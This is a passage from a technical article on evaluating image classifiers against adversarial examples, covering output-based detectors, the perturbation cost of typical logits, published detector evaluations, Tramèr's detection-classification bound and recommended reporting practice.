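| Between 1 and 20 | 3.2 | 7% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 5 | 67% |
| Exactly 15 | 6 | 100% |

Capping the margin at 20 doesn't increase the perturbation a minimum-norm attack needs, because its solution is already at the boundary. The cap doesn't reduce the success of a fixed-budget attack either. With a budget of 10, the attack could push the margin to 35, but it can also stop anywhere between distances 3 and 7, where the margin is between 0 and 20.

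The same is true of real networks. As a successful perturbation is gradually shrunk to zero, the wrong class's margin changes continuously from a positive value back to its negative starting value, so it passes through every value in between, including those just above zero. All the shrunken perturbations are within the budget and produce valid images. A perfect attack that succeeds without a cap on the margin can therefore succeed under any positive cap with the same budget.

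An attack that stops at the decision boundary can violate a cap on the top logit, such as the threshold by Ozbulak and colleagues, but this is unlikely if the attack lowers the original class's logit as fast as it raises the target's. For example, if the cat logit starts at 18 and the dog logit at 3, they meet at 10.5, well below the top logit of the clean image.

The lower limit in an output constraint increases the required perturbation. Requiring the margin to be between 10 and 20, because that is typical of the other class, raises the distance from 3 to 5. In the linear case, the network's sensitivity cancels out and the required perturbation grows by a factor of 1 + m/m₀, where m₀ is the correct class's lead on the clean image and m is the lowest lead allowed for the wrong class.

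How high the limit can be depends on how many clean images the defender is willing to reject. On the CIFAR-10 network in *ADS-C*, a detector that rejects leads below 1 would have a false positive rate of 2.4%, and a linear attack on an image with the median lead of 14.4 would need only 7% more perturbation to evade it. To match the whole clean distribution, the attacker would have to give the wrong class as large an average lead as the correct class had. This doubles the average perturbation if all classes have similar leads and sensitivities. (It is a different factor of two from the one relating robust detection to robust classification, which comes up in the next section.)

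Doubling the required perturbation can still keep the attack within its budget. In the earlier linear example for CIFAR-10, the attack would need 30% of the 8/255 budget instead of 15%.

A higher required margin also takes a larger perturbation in real networks, which aren't linear. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that raising κ, the margin the Carlini–Wagner attack aims for, increased the distortion and made the images easier to detect for MagNet, a defence that rejects images its trained networks cannot reconstruct well. An attacker who raises the margin to make the output more typical may therefore make the image less typical. However, an attack that also penalised the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation got about 90% of its MNIST examples past MagNet at κ = 15.

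*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) seems to show a much larger increase in perturbation. It combined a confidence check with a kernel-density check, which compares an image's features with those of clean images in the predicted class. With κ = 0, the attack evaded the density check but not the confidence check. With κ = 5, none of its examples on MNIST or CIFAR-10 evaded the density check.

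The two requirements are almost certainly compatible despite that result, because without a fixed budget the attacker could replace the image with a clean photograph of the target class that has a normal lead and a high density. The attack failed to find such a solution. The experiment shows that gradient descent can have difficulty meeting two requirements at once, but it doesn't measure how much perturbation is needed to meet them.

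### The cost of changing several logits

A class profile sets every logit, so its cost depends on how the logits respond to pixel changes together. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per logit and one column per pixel value, whose entries give the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the logits change by about Jδ. To change them by r, the attacker needs Jδ = r. An image has far more pixel values than logits, so many perturbations satisfy this. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and its squared norm, are

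$$\delta^* = J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} r \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta^*\rVert_2^2 = r^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} r$$

Multiplying δ* by J gives r, so δ* is a solution. Any other solution is δ* + v for some v with Jv = 0. Because δ* is a combination of the rows of J, and v is perpendicular to all of them, the squared norm of δ* + v is ‖δ*‖² + ‖v‖², which is at least ‖δ*‖². If only the margin matters, J has the single row w, and the formula gives 15/5 = 3 for the boundary in the example above.

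The entries of JJᵀ measure how far the logits' gradients overlap. Suppose the gradients of the "dog" and "wolf" logits both have length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9 because many of the same pixel changes make an image look more like either animal. Then:

- Raising both logits by 5 takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.03.
- Raising the dog logit by 5 and lowering the wolf logit by 5 takes a norm of 4.47.

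The two changes are equally large in logit space, but the second needs more than four times the perturbation. Logit mimicry measures closeness to the class average by Euclidean distance, which does not reflect this difference. An attacker can save perturbation by choosing, from all outputs that count as typical, the one with the smallest rᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r, which may be far from the class average.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

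- **The network is close to linear between the two outputs.** A typical output usually lies beyond the decision boundary, so this is a stronger assumption than it is for an attack that stops at the boundary.
- **J has full rank**, meaning that no logit's gradient is a combination of the others. Softmax probabilities break this rule, because they always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to zero.
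- **Pixel values have no limits.** The formula may ask for a pixel darker than black.
- **The budget is in the ℓ2 norm.** For the ℓ∞ norm there is no equally simple formula, although a linear programme can find the answer.

In *JMA*, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) based an attack on this formula. JMA searches all the outputs that the classifier would assign to the target class for the one that needs the smallest perturbation according to the Jacobian. It applies that perturbation and checks the label. If the label has not changed, it takes a small step in the same direction and recomputes the Jacobian. Once the label has changed, a binary search shortens the perturbation.

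JMA does not require typical outputs, but Tondi and colleagues compared it with LOTS, an attack that aims for the average logits of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded on every image, with a mean squared error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for JMA and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for LOTS. These errors correspond to ℓ2 norms of about 0.58 and 0.89, so LOTS needed 54% more perturbation. This conversion assumes that the figures are true mean squared errors, although the paper's formula is for the square root of that error. Under the paper's formula, JMA's ℓ2 norm would be 0.006, which is implausibly small.

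This falls within the range of the linear example, but it does not cleanly measure how much more perturbation typical logits require. LOTS is not designed to keep the perturbation small, so part of the 54% may be unnecessary. The classifier was also unusual in that it gave each class a codeword of 16 outputs and chose the class whose codeword matched best.

On a traffic-sign classifier with the usual one output per class, JMA did worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack. At success rates of 81% and 82%, its perturbations were about 40% longer, if the same reading of the error is right. The linear approximation was probably at fault, because both attacks were solving the same problem and JMA would have been optimal on a linear network. The number of updates JMA needed on the traffic signs, between 16 and 51, is also consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 it needed as few as 6.1 on average, six of which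 were the final binary search, so a single linear step was nearly always enough.

### What evading ten detectors cost

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* provides the most direct measurements of extra perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and, where an adaptive attack was needed, measured how much they had to change the images to fool both the classifier and the detector. They report comparable distortion figures for six of the ten. Without a detector, the mean ℓ2 distortion on MNIST was 2.05.

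| Detector | What it examines | Distortion on MNIST | Distortion on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | The image | 2.26 | Up by less than 5% |
| Separate neural network | The image | 2.31 | Up by less than 5% |
| Blur before classification | The image | No increase | Not given |
| Neural network attached to an inner layer | Hidden features | Not tested | 0.169 → 0.227 |
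| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | 3.81 | Detector ineffective |
| Dropout | Outputs of randomly altered networks | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times the original |

Evading the detectors that examined the image directly required at most 13% more perturbation. Evading those that examined hidden features or outputs generally required a larger increase, but its size varied widely, even for the same detector on different datasets.

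Evading the kernel density detector raised the distortion on MNIST by 86%, enough for people to start noticing the changes. However, Carlini and Wagner required each adversarial example to have a higher density than half of the clean training images, which was stricter than necessary. A detector with that threshold would reject half of all clean images, so evading a usable detector should take less distortion.

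On CIFAR-10, the same detector failed without any special effort from the attacker. In 80% of cases, the nearest adversarial example had a higher density than the original image, meaning that its features looked more typical by this measure.

The dropout detector classifies an image many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects it if the outputs vary too much. To evade it, an adversarial example has to keep its wrong label on many slightly different networks. Carlini and Wagner found that this took about as much distortion as fooling a separately trained network. Typical logits on the original network would not be enough, so the fivefold increase in distortion reflects the need for stable outputs as well as ordinary-looking ones.

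Even so, the resulting ℓ2 norm of 1.1 is smaller than the maximum of 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. This suggests that an output constraint can make the smallest successful perturbation several times larger and still have little effect on success at the usual budget. It doesn't guarantee that the attack would work within that budget, since a few pixels may have changed by more than 8/255.

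The dropout experiment also shows how much the measured increase in perturbation depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner first added the detector's uncertainty score directly to their loss, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then attacked many versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time.

Two of the remaining four detectors, one based on hidden layers and one on MMD, did not work even against ordinary attacks. The other two used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a weighted sum of common patterns. Restricting a simple classifier to the 25 most important patterns made it nearly three times as hard to attack, but it was still easier to attack than almost any standard convolutional network. The restriction did not help when applied to a convolutional network.

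### Limiting hidden activations instead of pixels

In all these experiments, the attacker tried to keep the pixel changes small while meeting a further requirement. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) drops the pixel budget and instead limits how much each neuron in a hidden layer may change. The limit is set in percentiles of the neuron's values over clean images. With a limit of ten percentage points, a neuron at its 50th percentile may move to anywhere between the 40th and the 60th, and one at its 97th may fall to the 87th. If the values are normally distributed, the first neuron may move about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, and the second may fall by about three quarters.

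Xu and colleagues chose percentiles because equal changes in activation can have very different visible effects. They enforced the limits with a penalty that grows as a neuron approaches its limit. The table compares their attack with an iterated sign attack whose pixel budget was 4% of the full range. Nearly every attack succeeded on the ordinary network, so they measured the wrong class's margin there.

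| Network | What the attack limited | Result | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pixels | Margin of 82 | 10.8 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hidden activations | Margin of 80 | 7.9 | 0.11 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Pixels | 58% success | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Hidden activations, tight limit | 61% success | 6.7 | 0.11 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Hidden activations, looser limit | 97% success | 21.8 | 0.22 |

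At similar strength, limiting the activations gave a smaller ℓ2 norm but a larger ℓ∞ norm than limiting the pixel changes. This doesn't contradict the inequality for M and T, because Xu and colleagues replaced the pixel budget with the activation limit instead of using both, and neither attack's set of allowed perturbations contains the other's. The sign attack also tends to change every pixel by the same amount, which uses the full ℓ∞ budget but produces a large ℓ2 norm.

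The attack still produced atypical outputs. A margin of 80 is far larger than the highest logit Ozbulak and colleagues found on genuine ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, which was about 52. One likely reason is that the limits keep each neuron close to its value on the original image, whereas a detector would compare an image labelled "dog" with clean images of dogs. Another is that Xu and colleagues allow the limits to apply to a separate reference network, which leaves the attacked network's activations unconstrained. Even if the limits apply to the attacked network itself, small changes in a hidden layer can add up to a large change in the logits.

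### Measuring the cost at a fixed budget

None of these studies varied an output constraint and a perturbation budget together. Kaya and colleagues measured how success fell as they put more weight on evading detection, but they used only one budget on their ordinary network. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) has a better design, though it studies a different constraint. It measures how much success an attack loses when a second limit is added to its existing budget.

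Shirian and colleagues set their main budget in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. A budget of 4 lets an attacker change four values from black to full brightness, or 400 values by 0.01 each. The researchers kept this budget fixed while they capped the change to any single value, tightening the cap in steps from no limit to 2/255. They ran the same attack at each step, then divided the success rate under each cap by the success rate without one.

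The experiments covered 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained network. In every case, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success when the change to each pixel was capped at 32/255 or tighter. At the tightest caps that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest pixel change fell by about 80%, so the large changes the uncapped attacks made to a few pixels were mostly unnecessary.

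Any perturbation allowed under a tight cap is also allowed under a looser one, so the true success rate can't rise as the cap tightens. But on a vision transformer, one attack's measured rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% at 32/255, then fell to 67.25% at 4/255. The uncapped attack had missed perturbations that would have succeeded. As a result, the success rate at 4/255 was 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by counting an image as successfully attacked under a loose cap whenever a run under a tighter cap succeeded.

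More searching also reduced the anomaly. On a ResNet-50, one run succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Five runs raised the rates to 92.4% and 94.4%, halving the gap.

How an attack applies the second limit matters even more. Shirian and colleagues normally enforced it at every step, so the attack could spread its changes over other pixels. They also ran attacks without it and cut off the excess at the end. For one attack, success was 91.9% with the limit enforced throughout and 3.8% with the excess cut off afterwards. The equivalent mistake for an output constraint would be to run ordinary PGD and count only the images that happen to have typical outputs. That would greatly overstate how much more perturbation the constraint requires, as the difference between PGD and logit mimicry against the noise test suggests.

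The same design could measure an output constraint:

1. Collect the network's outputs on clean images that it did not train on, and define nested regions for each class that contain, say, 99.9%, 99%, 95% and 50% of them.
2. Choose several budgets, starting with one so small that an unconstrained attack only sometimes succeeds.
3. Run the same attack for every combination of budget and region, and enforce the output constraint throughout.
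4. Count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and its final output lies in the region. Carry successes over to looser regions and larger budgets.
5. For each region, find the budget at which the attack reaches a chosen success rate, and compare it with the budget the attack needs without the constraint.

The last step gives the extra perturbation directly. A detector that accepts only the 99% region rejects 1% of clean images, so the regions also relate the extra perturbation to the detector's false positive rate.

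Enforcing the limit would be harder than it was for Shirian and colleagues. They could calculate the nearest perturbation that satisfied both of their limits, because both applied to pixel values. The images that produce typical logits usually form a complicated set, and the nearest perturbation that reaches it can't be calculated in the same way. The attack would have to use a penalty, as SIA does, and some of its failures would come from poor optimisation.

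Adversarially trained networks would need particular attention, because the budget is often barely enough to change the label. The results of the capped ℓ1 study also varied most on these networks. On two vision transformers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, one attack lost more than 5% of its success even at the loosest cap tested, 64/255. A second attack still met the 95% standard at 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. A researcher who used only the first attack would have concluded that even a loose cap made both networks harder to attack.

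## What output constraints mean for robustness evaluation

Running the same attack with and without an output constraint gives two success rates, and which one describes the system depends on how the system handles unusual outputs. If the system acts only on the predicted label, the unconstrained rate applies, because a wrong label does the same damage whether its logits are ordinary or extreme. The constrained rate applies if the system has a detector that rejects inputs with unusual logits, since the attacker then also has to get the wrong label past the detector.

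### One classifier in two systems

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an evaluator runs an ideal attack on it with a budget of 8/255. One version of the system has a detector that accepts only logits in the usual region for the predicted class.

| Images | What the attack can do | System without detector | System with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The label is wrong before any attack | Failure | Failure |
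| 30 | It cannot change the label | Correct | Correct |
| 25 | It can change the label and keep the logits usual | Failure | Failure |
| 35 | It can change the label, but only with unusual logits | Failure | Attack rejected |

Without the detector, robust accuracy is 30%. An evaluator who counted only attacks with typical outputs would miss 35 real failures and report 65%.

With the detector, those 35 attacks no longer produce a wrong answer, but 65% is still too high because the detector also rejects some clean images. If it rejects five, for example, they might be one that the classifier mislabels anyway, one from the group of 25, and three from the groups of 30 and 35. Only the last three are new failures, so the correct figure is 62%. That figure applies to the classifier and detector together, and anyone who reuses the classifier without the detector gets 30%.

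A cap on the margin alone does not stop a perfect attack, so the detector in this example must also set a minimum.

Rejecting an attacked input can also cause harm. A photo-sorting service can pass 35 rejected images to a person, but a car that rejects an image of a stop sign could fail to stop. Some attackers may only want to cause a rejection.

### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a precise definition for systems with a detector. Let f be the classifier and detector together, with an output that is either a class or ⊥, meaning rejection. Its robust risk with detection is

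$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right]$$

d measures distance, x̂ stands for any image within the budget, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The system succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and rejects or correctly labels each perturbed version. In the example it fails on 38 images, so the risk is 38%. Requiring a correct label on the clean version prevents a detector that rejects everything from getting a perfect score.

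The definition does not penalise a system for rejecting harmless perturbed images, such as photographs with faint noise. A detector can therefore score well even if it needlessly rejects noisy or compressed photographs, unless the evaluator includes some among the clean images.

Few papers on detectors report this risk, so Tramèr bounds it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the error rate on clean images. In the example, the detector rejects 5% of clean images and misses 25 of 90 attacks (28%), and the classifier misclassifies 10% of clean images. The sum is 43%, which is above the true risk of 38% because it counts some failures twice.

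### Why detection at ε implies classification at ε/2

Detecting attacks looks easier than classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr proves that the two are equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the budget. If a system f has a robust risk with detection of β at ε, then there is a classifier g, with no option to reject, whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. (Robust risk is 1 minus robust accuracy.) The proof constructs g from f. Given an image x̂, which may or may not be attacked, g works as follows:

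1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, output that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Take a clean image x on which f passes at ε, and let the attacker move it to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label must be correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

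$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so f must label x′ correctly too. Every image on which f passes at ε is therefore one that g classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε/2, which proves the claim.

An example on a number line, with a cat photograph at 0, shows where the guarantee ends. Suppose f accepts everything from −3 to 3 as "cat", rejects everything else up to a distance of 8, and accepts anything further away as "dog". Then f passes at ε = 8. If an attacker moves the photograph to 4, g searches from 0 to 8 and the only accepted images it finds are cats. If the attacker moves it to 5, g searches from 1 to 9 and might find a dog.

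The factor of two also appears at the largest possible budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right about more than one class. A detector can handle this attack by rejecting grey images. But with a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image of a cat into a clean photograph of a dog, which a useful detector has to accept.

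The search in step 2 makes g impractical because it covers a region with thousands of dimensions, and there is no efficient way to search that region exhaustively for a neural network.

The converse uses a similar construction. Given a classifier with a robust risk of β at ε/2, we can build a system that rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If the classifier is robust at a clean image x, every image within ε/2 of x gets the correct label, so the system accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to an image x′ that the classifier mislabels, the midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the system rejects x′. Its robust risk with detection at ε is therefore at most β.

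Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but it requires a midpoint, which the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms provide and a count of changed pixels does not when the count is odd. The resulting system may also reject many clean images, since its clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

### A plausibility check for detectors

Because of the theorem, evaluators should compare robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 to the best robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the latter was about 79% on CIFAR-10 for networks trained without extra data. A detector paper that reported 90% at 8/255 therefore also implied the existence of a classifier 11 percentage points better than any known one, though it would be impractically slow.

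The check would be weak if slow classifiers were much easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr says nobody knows whether they are, but gives some evidence that they aren't. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so these networks seem to lack data rather than computation. The classifier g needs no more training data than f, and uses its extra computation only when classifying.

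Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier that beat the state of the art. For example, one paper's results implied 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that budget had 30%. He describes the 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which is a little strong because three exceeded it by only two, four and seven percentage points, although his figures are lower bounds on what the papers implied.

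Another detector's results implied robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the original image with that one. The detector's evaluation used an adaptive attack, but the attack must have missed these replacements. Most of the 14 papers used no adaptive attacks. They showed that a detector caught certain fixed attacks and treated this as evidence about every attack.

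A detector can pass the check and still provide no protection. The noise test by Roth and colleagues passed because it implied a robust accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255, below the 79% for classifiers at 4/255. Yet the attacks that matched the logits of clean images defeated it completely at 8/255.

For certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, results closely match the rule that a detector has about the same robust accuracy as a classifier at half the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

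### Should the attacker know about the detector?

An evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that letting the attacker know both the model and the defence is "an unfair challenge to the defender", since the attacker can then design examples to avoid that defence. They also object to evaluations that limit only the perturbation, because heavily optimised examples are trivial to recognise from their logits.

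The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked method. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues accordingly assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, and calls for testing the system end to end. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is slightly more lenient. It allows defenders to keep some things secret, but says the attacker should know at least the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

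Even an attacker who knows only the architecture and the training algorithm can learn much of what a logit detector relies on. The attacker can train a similar network, measure its logits on clean images and aim for the middle of that range, without knowing the defender's exact threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues provide the main evidence for testing with informed attackers. Between 2017 and 2020, developers went from testing almost no new defences with adaptive attacks to testing nearly all of them. Yet all thirteen recent defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined failed against better attacks. One of the thirteen was designed to reject images with unusual class scores, so it directly tests an output constraint. Its developers had attacked all its components at once and could not break it, even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of four terms in its scores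 mattered much, attacked that one, and copied the class scores of clean images from other classes. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% at 8/255.

Another of the thirteen defenses had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where the grey-image argument limits any classifier to about 10% on ten equally common classes. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 5% at a budget of only 0.031.

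These results show that defenders' own adaptive tests are often too weak. All thirteen defences were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge, so the results are not evidence that every real attacker is well informed. Lack of access can handicap an attacker, as it did when Kaya and colleagues transferred their distribution-matching images to a second network.

Researchers can reasonably report how a system performs against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, as long as they label the result that way. The result can't support a general claim of robustness. Ozbulak and colleagues recommend their interquartile-range threshold only as a first filter.

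*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. By that standard, an output constraint that makes attacks more laborious adds robustness only if it also makes some images impossible to attack within the perturbation budget.

### Are failures on unnatural images excusable?

A different argument for discounting some attacks is that a classifier learns from natural images, so its errors on images that would never occur naturally are weak evidence of what it has learned. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested part of this argument in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using synthetic images where they could tell natural inputs from unnatural ones.

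One study uses 60 × 60 pixel images of a curve that either crosses itself or doesn't. A program draws each curve from a list of hidden parameters and works out the correct label from the curve's coordinates. Any image the program can draw counts as natural, so an attack on the hidden parameters always produces a natural image, while an attack on the pixels almost never does.

They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images and attacked it with PGD.

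| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.75% |
| Attack on the hidden parameters, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, ℓ2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after training with random pixel noise | 92.84% |

Nearly all of the network's vulnerability involved images that the program could not have drawn. The natural errors were also more understandable. The amount the hidden parameters must change before the true label flips gives an estimate of how hard an image is. About 53% of the clean images that the network misclassified were very close to such a flip, compared with 6% of ordinary images. The successful attacks on hidden parameters also tended to involve curves that people find ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats call such errors "excusable" and regard ordinary adversarial examples as obvious mistakes.

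The last row of the table is a good reason to count failures on unnatural images. Training with noise removed most of these failures, so developers could fix the defect, but an evaluation restricted to natural images would barely have revealed it. Attackers can also send unnatural images.

An output constraint does not select natural images. Logit mimicry, for example, alters a photograph of a cat so that its logits match the average for clean dog images. An evaluation with this constraint would count that attack and discard others with more extreme logits, although none of the images are natural.

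The experiment may also exaggerate how easily the two kinds of failure can be told apart in practice. Nobody can say exactly which photographs are natural, and Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even with their own curves, defending became harder at higher resolution. Accuracy after noise training was 88.52% with 120 × 120 pixels and the budget doubled to match.

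### Searching more of the output space

An output constraint narrows the outputs an attack may end with, but a good search often benefits from trying a wider range on the way. PGD usually restarts from several random points near the original image, and these points can have almost identical logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starting points that differ in their outputs instead. Their method, output diversified sampling, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. It then moves the image in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the logits:

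$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\,(w^\top Z(x))}{\lVert\nabla_x\,(w^\top Z(x))\rVert_2}$$

For a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck, weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 would start the attack from a more cat-like and less dog-like image. Two steps with these weights are enough before the attack switches to ordinary PGD, and the next restart would use new weights.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs of different starting points rose from 0.38 to 6.41. With 20 restarts and the same total computation, accuracy under attack fell from 46.06% to 44.45%, so the attack found about 160 more failures among the 10,000 test images. A tuned version of the attack lowered accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image, while an earlier attack that tried each wrong class in turn needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

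Better starting points also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, find smaller perturbations. Their average ℓ2 norm fell from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet. The method made little difference to either attack on MNIST.

An evaluator's attack should account for the output constraint while it searches, as the previous section explained, but given these results, it shouldn't discard every intermediate image with unusual logits. It can start from diverse outputs, use a penalty to bring the logits back into the accepted region, and require only the final image to pass the detector.

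### When the scale of the logits misleads an attack

An attack can also fail because the network's logits are unusually large or small. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to be robust, using the same search method with different losses. The table shows the accuracy that remained for two of the networks.

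| Loss | Network with very large logits | Network with very small logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.12% | 52.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.10% | 47.78% |
| Ratio of logit differences | 0.05% | 21.33% |
| Their own loss, "Jitter" | 0.02% | 7.54% |

With very large logits, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, as an earlier section described. Very small logits keep all the probabilities close together, so the loss barely changes from step to step and gives the attack little guidance. On the network with small logits, no prediction had a confidence above 0.51.

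Jitter first divides the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplies them by a constant, which never changes which class has the largest logit. On the network with small logits, rescaling alone reduced accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 52% to 18%. Most of the remaining improvement came from adding random noise to the outputs, which makes the attack more likely to target different wrong classes.

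Logit scale matters even more for an attack that has to produce typical outputs. If the attack penalises the squared distance from typical logits, the penalty is a hundred times as large for a network with logits ten times as large. A penalty weight that worked on one network could prevent the attack from changing any labels on another, and the second network would look robust. Dividing each logit by its standard deviation on clean images avoids this.

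Even without a scale problem, a higher loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two attacks altered the same image, from a CIFAR-style ten-class task, within 8/255. One reduced the correct class's probability to 30%, but no other class had more than 20%, so the classifier still predicted the correct class. The other left the correct class at 35% and raised a wrong class to 57%, which changed the prediction. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so it was higher for the failed attack (1.20) than for the successful one (1.06).

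Liu and colleagues maximise the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one. They do this in stages, lowering the correct class's probability first. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues recommend using a loss for which higher values always correspond to stronger attacks. The choice of loss matters especially with detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

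### Curves, attack ensembles and audits

Recent evaluation methods replace the single robust accuracy at 8/255 with a robustness–perturbation curve, which gives robust accuracy at every budget. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation for image i, or zero if the classifier already mislabels the clean image, the curve for n test images is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

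In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show that testing defences at one perturbation budget is not enough, because their ranking changes with the budget. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ norm.

They estimate the curve with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. A selection procedure divides a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, giving more to those that improve the estimate most. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensemble's curves were at least as close to the best known results as AutoAttack's on 12 of 13 networks not used in the selection for the ℓ2 norm, and on 10 of the 13 for the ℓ∞ norm. At the single standard ℓ∞ budget, however,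 AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks and found that only a few were consistently close to the best result. Their benchmark keeps the best perturbation an attack finds at any step, rather than its final one. This is even more useful with an output constraint, because an attack can find an image that fools both the classifier and the detector and then move away from it.

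As they stand, none of these tools tests a detector, because they count every misclassification as a success. Filtering their results afterwards would not fix this, since a detector might reject nearly all minimum-norm images for their small margins even if slightly larger perturbations would pass. The evaluator needs a second curve, in which dᵢ is the smallest perturbation that both changes the label and passes the detector. Scionis and colleagues also warn that their gradient-based attacks don't give faithful results for defences with non-differentiable parts. A detector's yes-or-no decision is non-differentiable, so the attack needs a smooth substitute for it.

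Curves still average over ordinary test images. Jung and Szyller look for worse cases by planting "canaries" in the training data. They take training images that should be easy to push over a decision boundary, replace each label with the most likely wrong class, and train the network as usual. They then check whether a small perturbation brings back the original label on the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1% canaries, perturbations at 8/255 brought back the original label for 91.10% of these mislabeled canaries, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images.

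The two rates measure different things. The canaries had false labels, and the attack only had to restore the true ones, which should be easier. The audit shows that some predictions can be very fragile even when the average is respectable, but it doesn't estimate how many ordinary images are that fragile.

### What to report

A report on a system with an output-based detector should let a reader recover the result both with and without it. That requires:

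- **Attack success with and without the output constraint, at several budgets.** Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the range until attacks succeed on every image. If they never do, the attack is probably broken.
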